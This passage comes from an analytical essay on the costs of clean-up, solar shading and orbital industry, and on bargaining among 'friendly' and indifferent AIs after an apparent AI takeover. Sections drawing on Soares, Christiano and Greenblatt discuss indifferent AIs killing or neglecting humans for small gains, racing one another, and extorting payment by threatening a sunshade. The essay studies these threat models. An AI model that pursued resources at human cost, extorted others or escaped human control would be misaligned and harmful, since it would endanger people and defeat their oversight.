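By Taylor and colleagues' figures, a plant that captures a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year needs an air intake 20 metres high and 1,000 kilometres long. Capturing all of today's emissions would take an intake of that height running once around the equator. It would also use between half and nearly twice the electricity the world generated in 2021, not counting the energy needed to compress the captured gas.

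That electricity has to be clean. If the power source emits a fraction *x* of what the machine captures, removing each net tonne takes 1/(1 − *x*) times as much energy. With coal power, a machine that uses five times the minimum energy would need 9.5 gigajoules per net tonne instead of 2.45. If the machine used ten times the minimum, the power station would emit more than the machine captured.

Taylor and colleagues also warn that carbon removal has no equivalent of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The friendly AIs therefore can't expect *k* to keep halving, but they could still build capture plants as fast as their rivals built power stations, if both kinds of plant took similar time and materials.

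Crushed rock might take less energy. Some minerals react with carbon dioxide spontaneously and give off heat, so the thermodynamic minimum doesn't apply. The reaction takes geological ages unless somebody grinds the rock to grains of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Absorbing a tonne of carbon dioxide takes roughly a tonne of rock, so matching today's emissions would require mining more than ten times the tonnage of all iron ore mined today. A machine economy could do this, but people would have to live among the mines and the dust, which may contain heavy metals.

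Catching the gas in the chimney, before it mixes with the air, takes the least energy. Jia and Kirk estimate that it uses a tenth to a hundredth as much as air capture. But the polluter owns the chimney, so the friendly AIs would need the polluter's consent or would have to use force.

### Poisons and oxygen

The thermodynamic minimum energy for separating a trace gas from air is still small, about 52 kilojoules per mole at one part per billion. Most of the energy goes into moving the air, because at that concentration a filter has to process 400 million tonnes of air to collect one tonne of a gas as heavy as chlorine.

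Suppose the fans use 100 joules per cubic metre of air. Passing the whole atmosphere through filters once would then take about 4 × 10²⁰ joules, or two-thirds of the energy humanity uses in a year. This would cripple today's economy but barely affect one 500 times as large. One pass a year would keep the amount of a steadily emitted gas in the air at about one year's emissions. The fans use the same energy however much poison the air contains, so *k* is highest for a poison that does its damage in tiny amounts.

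All this assumes that a filter can capture the pollutant. Carbon dioxide is mildly acidic, so alkaline materials can capture it from the air. Many fluorinated gases react with almost nothing, which makes them hard to filter out and is also why they last so long. Sulphur hexafluoride, for example, stays in the air for over 3,000 years. No good estimate of *k* exists for such gases, and nobody can estimate it for a pollutant that hasn't been identified.

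Oxygen is easier to analyse. Getting it back means splitting carbon dioxide or water, and splitting a mole of carbon dioxide takes at least the 394 kilojoules that burning the carbon released. The polluter got only 145 kilojoules of electricity from burning it, so *k* is at least 2.7. Burying the carbon dioxide doesn't restore the oxygen, which goes underground with it. However, the heat would become deadly before the loss of oxygen did.

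### Cancelling heat with shade

To keep its temperature steady despite waste heat, Earth must either radiate more energy into space or absorb less sunlight, because nobody can collect the heat from the air and bury it.

Reducing greenhouse gases would let more heat escape, but not nearly enough. Halving the carbon dioxide in the air lets out roughly 4 more watts per square metre. Offsetting the 20 watts per square metre that would warm Earth by 6 K would require cutting carbon dioxide to between 10 and 15 parts per million, and most crops would die from lack of it well before that.

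The remaining option is shade. Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, so cancelling 20 watts requires blocking about 9% of that sunlight. Each watt of sunlight blocked offsets one watt of waste heat, so shade can offset at most about 238 watts per square metre. If people can tolerate 6 K of warming and a fraction *f* of the sunlight is blocked, the most waste heat they can tolerate is about 20 + 238*f* watts per square metre.

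| Sunlight blocked | Waste heat at 6 K of warming | Extra doublings of industry |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 42 W per square metre | 1.0 |
| 20% | 68 W | 1.7 |
| 50% | 140 W | 2.8 |
| 100% | 258 W | 3.7 |

If industry doubles every year, even blocking all sunlight would delay the damage by less than four years. Climate feedbacks would make shading necessary sooner, but would hardly change the date when all sunlight had to be blocked.

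The need to grow plants lowers the limit on how much sunlight could be blocked. Greenhouse growers have a rule of thumb that 1% less light means up to 1% less yield, so farmers could probably cope with a 9% cut, but losing half the light would be catastrophic. The economist Jonathan Proctor and colleagues studied harvests after the eruptions of El Chichón and Mount Pinatubo, which put a haze into the upper atmosphere. They estimated in 2018 that the harm to crops from weaker, scattered sunlight would roughly cancel the benefit of cooler weather.

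A more selective shade could do better. About half of the energy in sunlight is at wavelengths that plants can't use for growth, mostly infrared. A shade that blocked only those could in principle allow almost three doublings without taking away light that crops need. It would still cool unevenly, because factories give off heat day and night while a shade works only by day and mostly in the tropics. Less sunlight also means less evaporation, and so less rain.

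### What a shade would cost

The astronomer Roger Angel designed the best-known shade in space. *Feasibility of cooling the Earth with a cloud of small spacecraft* (2006) proposes blocking 1.8% of sunlight with trillions of thin glass craft, each weighing about a gram. They would sit near the inner Lagrange point, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where a spacecraft can stay between Earth and the Sun. Centauri Dreams gives their total mass as 20 million tons. Angel thought the shade could be ready in about 25 years for a few trillion dollars, and expected it to last 50 years. Blocking 9% would take nearly five times as many craft.

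Each kilogram of this shade would cancel about 110 kilowatts of heat. Lifting that kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, and it would cancel that much heat in ten minutes. In 2023, the astrophysicist Benjamin Bromley and colleagues studied dust as a simpler alternative and found that the same 1.8% would take more than 10 million tonnes. They also found that dust launched from the Moon would shade Earth for only days at a time, so someone would have to keep launching more.

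Particles in the stratosphere would be quicker to deploy. Aircraft would release sulphur about 20 kilometres up, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. Physics World reports that maintaining 1 °C of cooling with one aircraft design would cost about $43 billion a year. With a newer, cheaper design, 267 uncrewed planes could deliver a million tonnes of material a year, according to SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought*. The planes would cost $5.34 billion to buy and about $930 million a year to fly, not counting airbases or the material. Cooling by 1 °C would take at least ten times as many planes.

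Including feedbacks, 1 °C of cooling corresponds to about 1.25 watts per square metre. At $43 billion a year for that cooling, cancelling a kilowatt of waste heat costs about 7 cents a year. Even at one cent per kilowatt-hour, the polluter would pay nearly $90 a year for a kilowatt of continuous power. So *k* is below a thousandth, and Angel's shade is at least as cheap.

The cost of particles may not hold at much larger scales. Cancelling 20 watts would take at least 16 times as much material as cooling by 1 °C, and the climate scientists Ulrike Niemeier and Claudia Timmreck found in 2015 that each extra tonne of sulphur cools less than the one before. But even if costs rose a hundredfold, *k* would still be below a tenth.

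### If the shade fails

A shade offsets warming but leaves its cause in place. Sulphur droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so planes must keep flying to replace them. If they stop, the warming returns quickly, which climate researchers call termination shock. Suppose a shade blocks 20% of sunlight while industry gives off 68 watts per square metre. If the shade disappeared, the planet would warm by about 1.6 K in the first year, using the same ocean figure as before. The warming would eventually reach about 13 K, on top of the 6 K that people were already enduring.

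ECGI's *Cooling the planet on credit*, an article on the financial risks of geoengineering, warns that stopping a programme becomes more harmful the longer it runs. In a fast-growing economy, this dependence on the programme could build up in two years. Anyone able to shoot down the planes or disable the spacecraft could then hold humanity hostage. Carbon removal is much safer in this respect, since buried carbon dioxide mostly stays buried when the machines stop.

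Polluters may pollute more because somebody else is cleaning up. *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction* (Clark, 2025) argues that common justifications for solar geoengineering, taken to their logical conclusion, imply using it to slow emission cuts. Widely used economic models of the climate give the same result. This worry applies more to people than to indifferent AIs, which would not have cut their emissions for the sake of the climate anyway. It could still weaken the friendly AIs' position in a negotiation, because an AI asked to pollute less could reply that a bigger shade would be cheaper.

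### Who sets the temperature?

Shading is so cheap that a single party could pay for too much of it, whereas the usual problem with public goods, such as emission cuts, is that too few parties pay. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) calls this party the "free driver". In his model, each nation has a preferred amount of shading and loses λ for every unit above that amount and 1 − λ for every unit below. Shading is assumed to cost nothing, so any nation that wants more adds it, and the world ends up with the largest amount that any nation prefers.

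Weitzman regards this as a danger and proposes a voting rule in which an increase in shading would need a share λ of the votes, perhaps three-quarters, and a decrease would need 1 − λ. He proves that this rule produces the amount of shading with the smallest total loss. Friendly AIs would much prefer no such vote, because a minority can be the free driver but can't win three-quarters of the votes.

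Weitzman assumes that nobody can undo the shading, and the free driver wins only if that is true. Parker, Horton and Keith examine how somebody could undo it in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (2018). A "countervailing" method adds something that warms the planet, such as a strong greenhouse gas. A "neutralizing" method removes the shade, for example by making the droplets clump together and fall.

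Parker and colleagues analyse a simple game in which state A decides whether to shade the planet, and state B then decides whether to counteract the shading. B would rather counteract the shading than let it work, but both states would rather have no shading than pay for shading that is cancelled out. A can foresee B's response, so A never starts. The ability to counteract shading therefore amounts to a veto, though Parker and colleagues add that bluffing could lead to a dangerous contest of cooling against warming.

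They also set three conditions for a credible threat. Counteracting the shade must be cheap compared with the harm B expects from the shade, the side effects on health and the environment must be tolerable, and the warming agent must not stay in the air much longer than the cooling one. The last two conditions restrain governments because they have people to protect. An indifferent AI has no such concern and could release sulphur hexafluoride. However, the veto might not deter friendly AIs, because even a partly cancelled shade is worth having if everybody will die without one.

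Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, let both sides act at once and choose how far to go. Country *i* changes the temperature by gᵢ, the total change is T = g_A + g_B, and each country's payoff is

−(b/2)(Tᵢ − T)² − (c/2)gᵢ²,

where Tᵢ is the change it wants, *b* measures how much it cares and *c* sets the cost. Their estimates are *b* = 17.95 and *c* = 8.35, in billions of dollars per degree squared.

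Suppose A wants 4.1 degrees of cooling and B wants only 0.1. If B can't warm the planet, A cools it by 2.8 degrees for about $33 billion. If B can warm it, A cools by 5.2 degrees and B warms by 3.4. Together they spend $160 billion and end up with 1.7 degrees of cooling. Heyen and colleagues call this a "climate clash". If warming costs a fifth as much as cooling, the net cooling falls to 0.7 degrees.

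The two countries may sign a treaty to avoid a clash. If they want fairly similar temperatures, they may agree on a moderate amount of shade. If their preferred temperatures are far apart, the model usually predicts a moratorium, in which neither side intervenes. Under enough waste heat, a moratorium would kill everyone outdoors, though economists might welcome it as a peaceful outcome.

These contests arise only if the opponent cares about the temperature. For an indifferent AI, *b* is close to zero, so it would spend nothing on undoing the shade for that reason. But it might have other motives. If it owns solar panels, a 9% cut in sunlight would reduce their output by about 9%. It could also threaten to break the shade to extract payment, much as Parker and colleagues fear that a single country could extort concessions. Opposition would probably be weakest where waste heat is the main danger,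 since industry there would run mostly on fusion or power from space.

An opponent could also attack the planes. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) estimates that about ten states could build the aircraft to cool the planet by 1 °C by 2050, but that only the United States and China, each of which has between 15% and 20% of world output, could do it against strong opposition. Horton and colleagues think nobody can know in the abstract whether either could stop the other. *Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Is Feasible With Existing Aircraft* (Duffey, Henry and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing large jets could release particles at lower altitudes near the poles. That would let more actors start, but each tonne of particles would produce less cooling, and they would still have to defend their planes.

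### The range of *k*

| Harm | *k* against the polluter's energy | *k* against all its spending | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 0.5–3.3 with coal power, and never below 0.2 for air capture | 0.03–0.3 | The minimum is firm, but published costs differ tenfold |
| Long-lived poisons | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on whether a filter can bind the gas |
| Lost oxygen | At least 2.7 | Roughly 0.3 or more | The minimum is firm, and real machines would need more |
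| Waste heat, while shade is possible | Below 0.001 | Below 0.0001 | Nobody has tried it at scale, and costs rise with the amount |
| Waste heat beyond that | No finite value | No finite value | Firm, because Earth has only 238 W of sunlight per square metre to lose |

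## What would it cost the other AIs to leave Earth livable?

Clean-up can't keep pace with waste heat for long, so the indifferent AIs eventually have to hold back. How hard it is to get them to do so depends on the cost of restraint, *c*, which is the fraction of its resources or future share that an AI loses by holding back. An AI that would lose a billionth might agree for almost any reward, while one that would lose half might fight a war to avoid holding back. Both figures are realistic, and which one applies depends mostly on whether all the AIs hold back together or one does so alone.

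### If they all wait

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would destroy them for small gains. It could use the energy in living things as well as the Sun's. He says, from memory, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. That is roughly right, but the total is small. Burning all life on Earth, which contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, would release about 2 × 10²² joules. An economy large enough to warm the planet by 6 K would use that much energy in less than a month.

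Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied below the post that the argument needed numbers. He guesses that an AI gains between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources by killing everybody. The largest part of that gain comes from avoiding the delay involved in keeping Earth livable enough for people to survive, which he puts at "more like a month than a year". The delay would be hours or days if AI developed as suddenly as Soares's colleagues tend to expect.

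Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) gives similar figures. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually reach. But with a delay of only a month, people might survive only in shelters on a planet with boiling oceans. Preserving Earth itself would take more, though he still expects it to use less than a billionth of those resources. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning detailed brain scans that run on computers, might take a trillionth.

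Neither author shows a calculation, but the step from a month to a billionth is easy to check. A spacecraft that left today at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away. The universe is expanding, so this boundary moves inward by about one light year per year. The volume inside it depends on the cube of its radius, so a year's delay loses

3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion

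of everything within reach. A month's delay loses one part in 66 billion, near the middle of Christiano's range.

The month is much less certain, but even if it is badly wrong, shared restraint could still take little from the other AIs. By the same calculation, waiting five and a half years would lose them a billionth. Giving up fossil fuels might require a longer wait. At the slower pace Binder expects without fossil fuels, the nine doublings before waste heat becomes dangerous would take almost nine years longer. That delay would still lose the other AIs only about one part in 600 million, and cheaper solar panels would reduce the loss.

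These fractions are tiny only for an AI that wants distant galaxies and doesn't mind waiting for them. Greenblatt makes an exception for AIs that would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. Even a slightly impatient AI would qualify. If it values next year's resources 1% less than this year's, it loses about 0.08% from a month's delay, 800 times Greenblatt's threshold. At 5% a year, it loses 14% from a three-year wait. Christiano also mentions AIs that might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. For them, the rest of the universe is no substitute, and *c* could be close to one.

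Soares also argues that an AI would have reason to kill people because they might build a rival superintelligence. Christiano thinks a powerful AI could make this danger negligible using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter on the post adds that assigning several AI guards to every human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans. If the friendly AIs already hold a good part of the world's power, though, the other AIs face stronger rivals than any that people could build.

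A trillionth of present world income is about $100 a year, and Christiano observes that most societies would pay far more than that for all sorts of causes. An AI that cared about people even slightly would have reason to leave Earth livable. Greenblatt adds, though, that organisations seldom get round to their smallest priorities, however cheap they are. An AI that doesn't care at all would want something in return for waiting, but it wouldn't need much if the others waited too.

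### If only one of them waits

Suppose an economy doubles every *T* months and one AI waits for τ months while its rivals keep growing. Afterwards it is smaller than it would have been by

c = 1 − 2^(−τ/T).

| Doubling time | Loss from waiting a month | Loss from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.8% | 29% |
| 1 year | 5.6% | 50% |
| 6 months | 11% | 75% |
| 1 month | 50% | 99.98% |

Even the smallest loss in the table is more than a billion times the loss from a month's delay when everybody waits. If all the AIs wait, each keeps the same share of the total, however fast the economy was growing, but an AI that waits alone loses part of the future to its rivals.

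Christiano makes the same distinction. Going a few days faster gives society hardly anything in the long run, but it can give one AI a much larger share. He considers such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die out after an AI takeover. Greenblatt lists an industrial race without effective coordination among the reasons a slight wish to keep people alive might not save them. He puts the chance that any of these reasons applies at around 20%, which may be too low for a world that begins with many rival AIs.

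The loss is worst when restraint makes an AI grow more slowly for years. If one AI gives up fossil fuels and doubles every two years while the rest double every year, after nine years it will be 96% smaller than if it had kept up. Earth would be spared that AI's smoke but would still be full of smoke from the others.

Whether the loss is permanent depends on who owns the rest of the solar system. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman considers a country with a year's lead. If its machinery doubled 12 times in that year, it would have 4,096 times as much as when it started, and its robots could occupy the Moon and the asteroids before anyone else arrived. Rivals might later match its technology but would have no comparable resources left to use it on. Shulman notes that much of Earth is open to the same kind of race, since most sunlight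 falls on oceans and Antarctica.

This suggests a way to reduce the loss to an AI that holds back alone. If the AIs divided up space in advance and could trust each other to respect the borders, an AI that waited would still have its asteroids. Its loss would shrink from several per cent towards the one part in 66 billion of distant galaxies that a month's delay loses. Critch's three organisations divided space this way. Such a division works only if a slower AI can hold its territory against a faster one, and Binder points out that if production doubles every year, an AI with a two-year lead can produce four times as much, including weapons.

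Without secure borders, each AI may wait for the others to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, model companies whose race raises the risk of ruin. Each company wants them all to stop but doesn't want to stop first. If the companies learn of each other's decisions slowly, the race can go on forever. If they learn fast enough, the race always ends in finite time, but they go too far by an amount comparable to what they expect to add before noticing a stop. But faster news also makes it more attractive to wait for proof that a rival has stopped.

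Industry's overshoot could be small or fatal, depending on how fast it grows. If the AIs take three months to confirm that a rival has stopped building, industry grows by 19% in that time if it doubles yearly, and eightfold if it doubles monthly. With eightfold growth, an economy that was about to warm Earth by 6 K would instead warm it by nearly 40 K. Large factories are at least hard to hide, because their waste heat is visible from orbit.

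Shulman thinks many people would happily accept an economy that doubled every year instead of every month if they could be sure their rivals had slowed down too. He sees fear of falling behind as the main obstacle, and expects that an agreement among the great powers could slow growth significantly. The same reasoning should apply to AIs. An indifferent AI has no wish to heat the planet quickly, and mostly needs to know that it won't fall behind its rivals by going slowly.

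### The machines' own interest in a cool planet

Heat makes machines less efficient, but this is a weak reason for restraint. Power stations get less work out of their fuel when the air that cools them is warmer, and the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information rises in proportion to absolute temperature. Warming from 288 to 294 K raises that minimum by 2%, and even 42 K of warming raises it by only 15%. Between those two levels of warming, the industry producing the heat grows more than eightfold, so its owners do far more computing. Under the simple energy balance, further growth always adds computing. Even in very hot conditions, each doubling of power gives about 1.7 times as much.

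The machines need Earth to stay cool enough for them to work. Chips that run at 80 °C can't shed heat into 80 °C air. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives an average surface temperature of 80 °C when industry releases about 300 watts per square metre. That is almost four doublings of heat release beyond the level that warms Earth by 6 K. AIs could release even more heat if they built electronics that tolerate higher temperatures.

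Water vapour might stop them much sooner. Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated in 2013 that a planet with a steamy atmosphere can't radiate more than about 282 watts per square metre, however hot its surface gets. If it takes in more, it keeps warming until its oceans have boiled away, a process called a runaway greenhouse. Earth already absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, which leaves room for 44 watts of waste heat. Industry would reach that level only about one doubling after the threshold for 6 K of warming. The real limit is probably higher, because much of Earth's air is dry and lets more heat escape.

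The machines' limit is between one and four doublings above the human limit. Even at the lower end, Earth would warm by about 12 K, enough to make most inhabited places deadly at times, so an AI that protected only its own machines would stop too late to protect people.

An AI might not stop even there, since one with a tenth of the world's industry suffers only about a tenth of the damage its heat does to machines. It might also plan to leave Earth. If the planet gained 100 watts per square metre more than it could radiate, the oceans would take over 2,000 years to boil away. The surface would become too hot for electronics long before that, but an industry that doubles every year may not need the surface for long.

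### Moving industry off the planet

The other AIs could keep Earth livable with the least sacrifice by leaving it, provided they left early enough. Shulman suggests moving industries that use a lot of energy to produce information off Earth, since their products weigh nothing and nobody needs to live near them. People could then keep the oceans free of floating solar panels.

Companies have begun to try this with computing. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a test satellite with four of its AI chips to see how they cope with vibration, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). On 25 November, the American communications regulator allowed SpaceX to launch a million satellites that would serve as data centres, under the name Starmind. According to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data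 Centers*, the company must have one in orbit by 2033, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Eight other companies have similar plans. SpaceX's large Starship rocket was still making test flights in November (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

The main attraction of space is energy. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) explains that solar panels in a suitable orbit get stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on the ground. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. If he is right, AIs would move much of their computing there without being asked, but they wouldn't have to leave Earth to do it. Soares's point about the biosphere also applies to factory sites, because an AI that can use both places has no reason to give one up.

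The first constellation would also use far less power than it would take to overheat Earth. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) considers satellites that each give off 100 kilowatts. A million of them would use 10¹¹ watts, which is about half a per cent of humanity's present energy use and a hundred-thousandth of the amount that would warm Earth by 6 K.

Low orbits are a poor place to put the heat, too. Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that the Starmind satellites would fly between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up. Earth fills between a quarter and a third of the sky at those heights, so that fraction of the satellites' waste heat would fall on the planet if they radiated equally in all directions. Moving all of industry into such orbits would gain people at most two doublings. At the height of television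 satellites, some 36,000 kilometres, the fraction is only about 0.6%. Radiators that kept their edges towards Earth would send less heat to it at either height.

### What the launches would do to the air

Moving a single computer into orbit seems to cause little pollution. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) considers a 10-kilogram unit that uses 2 kilowatts. Launching it on a fully reusable Starship would burn 120 kilograms of methane and release about 330 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Running it on Earth with electricity from natural gas would release roughly 8,000 kilograms a year. The methane contains about as much energy as the unit would use in five weeks.

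Rockets do a different kind of damage because they release much of their exhaust high in the atmosphere. *Space Sustainability* (2026) cites an estimate that a typical rocket burns two-thirds of its propellant above the tropopause, where the stratosphere begins. Launches currently cause less than 0.1% of ozone loss, but some studies project a significant effect by 2050. Rocket soot also stays in the air much longer than soot from the ground, according to University College London research described in *Soot from rocket launches is polluting Earth's upper atmosphere* (Dumé, 2026).

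*SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* cites an estimate from Ars Technica that Starmind alone might need up to 77,000 launches, or about 15,300 a year. The world made 324 orbital launches in 2025. The regulator ruled that environmental effects were outside its jurisdiction.

Satellites also pollute when they re-enter the atmosphere. Those in low orbit last about five years, then burn up and leave a fine dust of aluminium oxide. Research cited in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* assumes 10,000 tonnes of this dust a year and finds that the springtime ozone hole would weaken. Musk's goal implies between 100 and 1,000 times as much, so the result is weak evidence that dust on that scale would be safe.

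Rockets would not work for an economy near the heat limit. Putting 10¹⁶ watts of computing into orbit would take five trillion of the 2-kilowatt units. Launching them would release some 1,650 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 40 years of today's emissions. It would also put around 900 billion tonnes of water vapour above the tropopause, roughly 600 times what the stratosphere normally holds. Much of that water would freeze and fall, but the rest would trap heat and help destroy ozone. The AIs would have to launch without burning fuel, for example with electric catapults, or send up a small set of machines that could build the rest from material on the Moon and asteroids.

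### How long a delay would the move cause?

The second method determines how plausible Christiano's month is. Suppose that AIs can shift their growth into space when Earth reaches the human heat limit. If they ignore that limit, they can double *m* more times on Earth before heat stops the machines, and then they have to go to space anyway. Let doubling take a time *T* on Earth and *S* in space. The restrained AIs make those *m* doublings in space instead, so restraint delays them by

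m(S − T).

An AI that moves out alone, while its rivals use up the remaining room on Earth, ends up smaller than it would have been by the fraction

c = 1 − 2^(−m(1 − T/S)).

The table takes *m* between one and four, for the machines' heat limit, and a doubling time of one year on Earth.

| Doubling time in space | Delay if all move | Loss to an AI that moves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on Earth | None | None |
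| 10% longer | 1 to 5 months | 6–22% |
| 50% longer | 6 months to 2 years | 21–60% |
| Twice as long | 1 to 4 years | 29–75% |

Christiano's one-month figure therefore holds only if machines multiply almost as fast in space as on Earth, or if the economy doubles much more often than once a year. If it doubled every month on Earth, moving to space would delay everybody by only one to four months, even if doubling took twice as long there. But faster growth doesn't reduce the loss for an AI that moves alone, because that loss depends on the ratio between the two doubling times, not on how long they are.

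The model could understate the AIs' losses because it assumes that they already have enough industry in space to take over when growth on Earth stops. If they had only a thousandth as much there as on Earth, the space industry would need ten doublings to catch up. At one doubling a year, total output would stay nearly flat for a decade. A patient AI would lose only about one part in 550 million of the reachable universe in that time, but a rival that kept building on Earth would be far ahead.

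With an early start on industry off Earth, the other AIs would avoid most of what they would otherwise give up by leaving Earth livable, and starting early doesn't need everybody's consent. Friendly AIs could develop the first factories that reproduce themselves on the Moon and give the designs away. That would be a best-shot contribution, meaning that one group's success is enough for everyone, as with deflecting an asteroid. Every improvement in those factories would reduce what AIs that care nothing about people give up by leaving Earth alone.

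## Could the friendly AIs pay for restraint?

If the other AIs would lose only a little by leaving Earth livable, the friendly AIs could offer to compensate them. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives the classic reason to think such deals are possible. Coase argued that a factory and the neighbours who suffer from its smoke can often settle between themselves who should bear the loss. Economists had usually asked how to stop the smoke, but Coase objected that stopping it harms the factory, so one side loses either way.

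### The farmer and the rancher

Coase imagines a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year, three steers destroy 6 tons, and a ton sells for $1. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, a third steer costs $3 in compensation. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of that steer, and a rancher who keeps it turns down $3. The law therefore changes who pays whom but not the size of the herd, because the third steer costs the rancher the same either way.

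Later economists turned this into the Coase theorem. As *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) states it, if property rights are well defined and bargaining is costless, the outcome is efficient and doesn't depend on who first held the rights. According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), Coase never set out to state a theorem and used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction.

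"Efficient" here means only that the side that would pay more gets its way, and nobody can pay more than they own. Suppose the friendly AIs own 1% of everything and would give all of it to save humanity, while the others would lose 2% of their wealth by holding back. The efficient outcome is then a dead planet. If people had owned the atmosphere from the start, the polluters would have had to buy it from them, and hardly anyone would sell the air they breathe. So it matters a great deal who holds the rights at first, at least when one side is poor and has everything at stake.

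The farmer in the example can also build a fence for $9 a year, so the farmer never pays more than that, however many cattle the rancher threatens to keep. A cheap fallback would likewise limit what the other AIs could charge for restraint. A shade in the stratosphere is one such fallback while waste heat is still low. Enclaves would be a worse one because people in them would lose the outdoors, and the friendly AIs might pay a lot to avoid that.

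### Rights, meters and promises

Coase points out that nobody can buy a right until it is clear who holds it. AIs with no common government would have no court to decide that. In practice, an AI would have the right to pollute if nobody could stop it, so the friendly AIs would have to pay. The AIs could bargain on that basis as long as all sides agreed on who could stop whom.

Heat would be easy to measure. One per cent of the heat needed to warm Earth by 6 K is 10¹⁴ watts, five times humanity's present energy use, and satellites would detect it. The total amount of carbon dioxide in the air is also easy to measure, but it is harder to tell who emitted it when several AIs share a region. The worst case is a gas that does damage at a few parts per billion. A contract can't ban a gas that nobody has yet recognised as dangerous, so it would have to define the harm by its results, such as failing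 crops, and the parties would then argue about who caused them.

The promise also has to last for centuries, because people will need Earth for that long, though the temptation to break it should shrink as the AIs' industry grows in space. An AI whose industry is all on Earth has a good use for another factory site here. After ten doublings in space, it would own about a thousand times as much, and the same site would matter about a thousandth as much to it. The first decade or two would be the hardest. But an AI that wanted Earth in particular would stay dangerous, and one that had grown a thousandfold would have little to fear from partners that had not.

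### The last signature

Suppose ten indifferent AIs would each lose 1 unit by holding back, and the friendly AIs would pay up to 100 units to save Earth. Ten units should be enough to compensate them all, but if nine AIs have already agreed to hold back for 1 unit each, the tenth can ask for almost 91, because the other nine agreements achieve little without its own. Every AI can foresee this, so each wants to be the last to agree.

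Fast growth makes the last signature so valuable. If industry doubles every year, a hold-out with 1% of the world's industry would need less than seven years to replace everything the others had shut down.

Even a hold-out that had no plans to grow might start growing once the others stopped. Economists call this leakage. When some countries burn less coal, its price falls and other countries burn more. Harstad reports that most estimates put leakage at 5–25% of the original cut, though one long-run estimate reaches 130%, meaning the cut raises total emissions. AIs have no workers to relocate, so they could move factories more easily than human companies can, and the higher estimates probably fit them better.

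The friendly AIs could make one offer to everybody, with equal payments, a deadline, and nothing for anyone unless all sign. An AI that refused would then lose its own payment. This works only if the other AIs believe there will be no second offer. That is hard to believe of friendly AIs, because they would want to try again if the deadline passed and humanity was still in danger, which puts them in a weaker bargaining position than a buyer that cared less.

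The friendly AIs would also have trouble cooperating with each other, since each would prefer the others to pay. In one version of Harstad's model, identical countries decide for themselves whether to join a coalition that protects the climate, and only three join. If the coalition can also pay outsiders to leave fuel in the ground, and makes each a take-it-or-leave-it offer, only two join, because being paid is more attractive than paying.

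### Buying the coal

Harstad's main proposal avoids most of these problems by having the coalition buy the fuel instead of a promise to burn less of it. Suppose that coal sells for $100 a tonne once prices have settled, and that each tonne burned does $40 of harm to the countries that care about the climate. A foreign mine that spends $95 to dig a tonne earns only $5 on it. The coalition could buy the rights to that tonne for $10 and leave it in the ground, and both sides would gain. It would keep buying until it owned all the foreign coal that costs between $60 and $100 a tonne to dig.

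The outsiders are left with cheap mines, which they will run at full capacity whether the price is $90 or $100, and expensive ones that aren't worth opening at either price. The coalition can now close some of its own mines without leakage, because the outsiders won't mine more coal when the price rises to $100. Harstad proves that trade in deposits leads to the efficient outcome in this model, even though each sale involves only two parties and the outsiders don't care about the climate. The assumption that outsiders don't care fits indifferent AIs better than it fits most countries.

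Such purchases can be very cheap. In 1987, Conservation International and the Frank Weeden Foundation paid $100,000 for $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt in exchange for the protection of nearly 4 million acres of forest and grassland, which works out to about two and a half cents an acre.

The friendly AIs would need to buy roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the world's coal and leave it in the ground. By the same rough assumptions as earlier, burning between 18% and 37% of the world's coal would warm Earth by another 6 K. If solar panels had become cheap by then, most of the coal would hardly be worth mining, and its owners might sell it for very little.

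Harstad lists several ways the plan could fail. Owners might search harder for new deposits because they could sell them, or find cheaper ways to dig. A country might also sell a deposit and later seize it back. Where that is a risk, the coalition should rent deposits instead of buying them. An AI with a large army could likewise seize back a deposit it had sold to a buyer with a small one.

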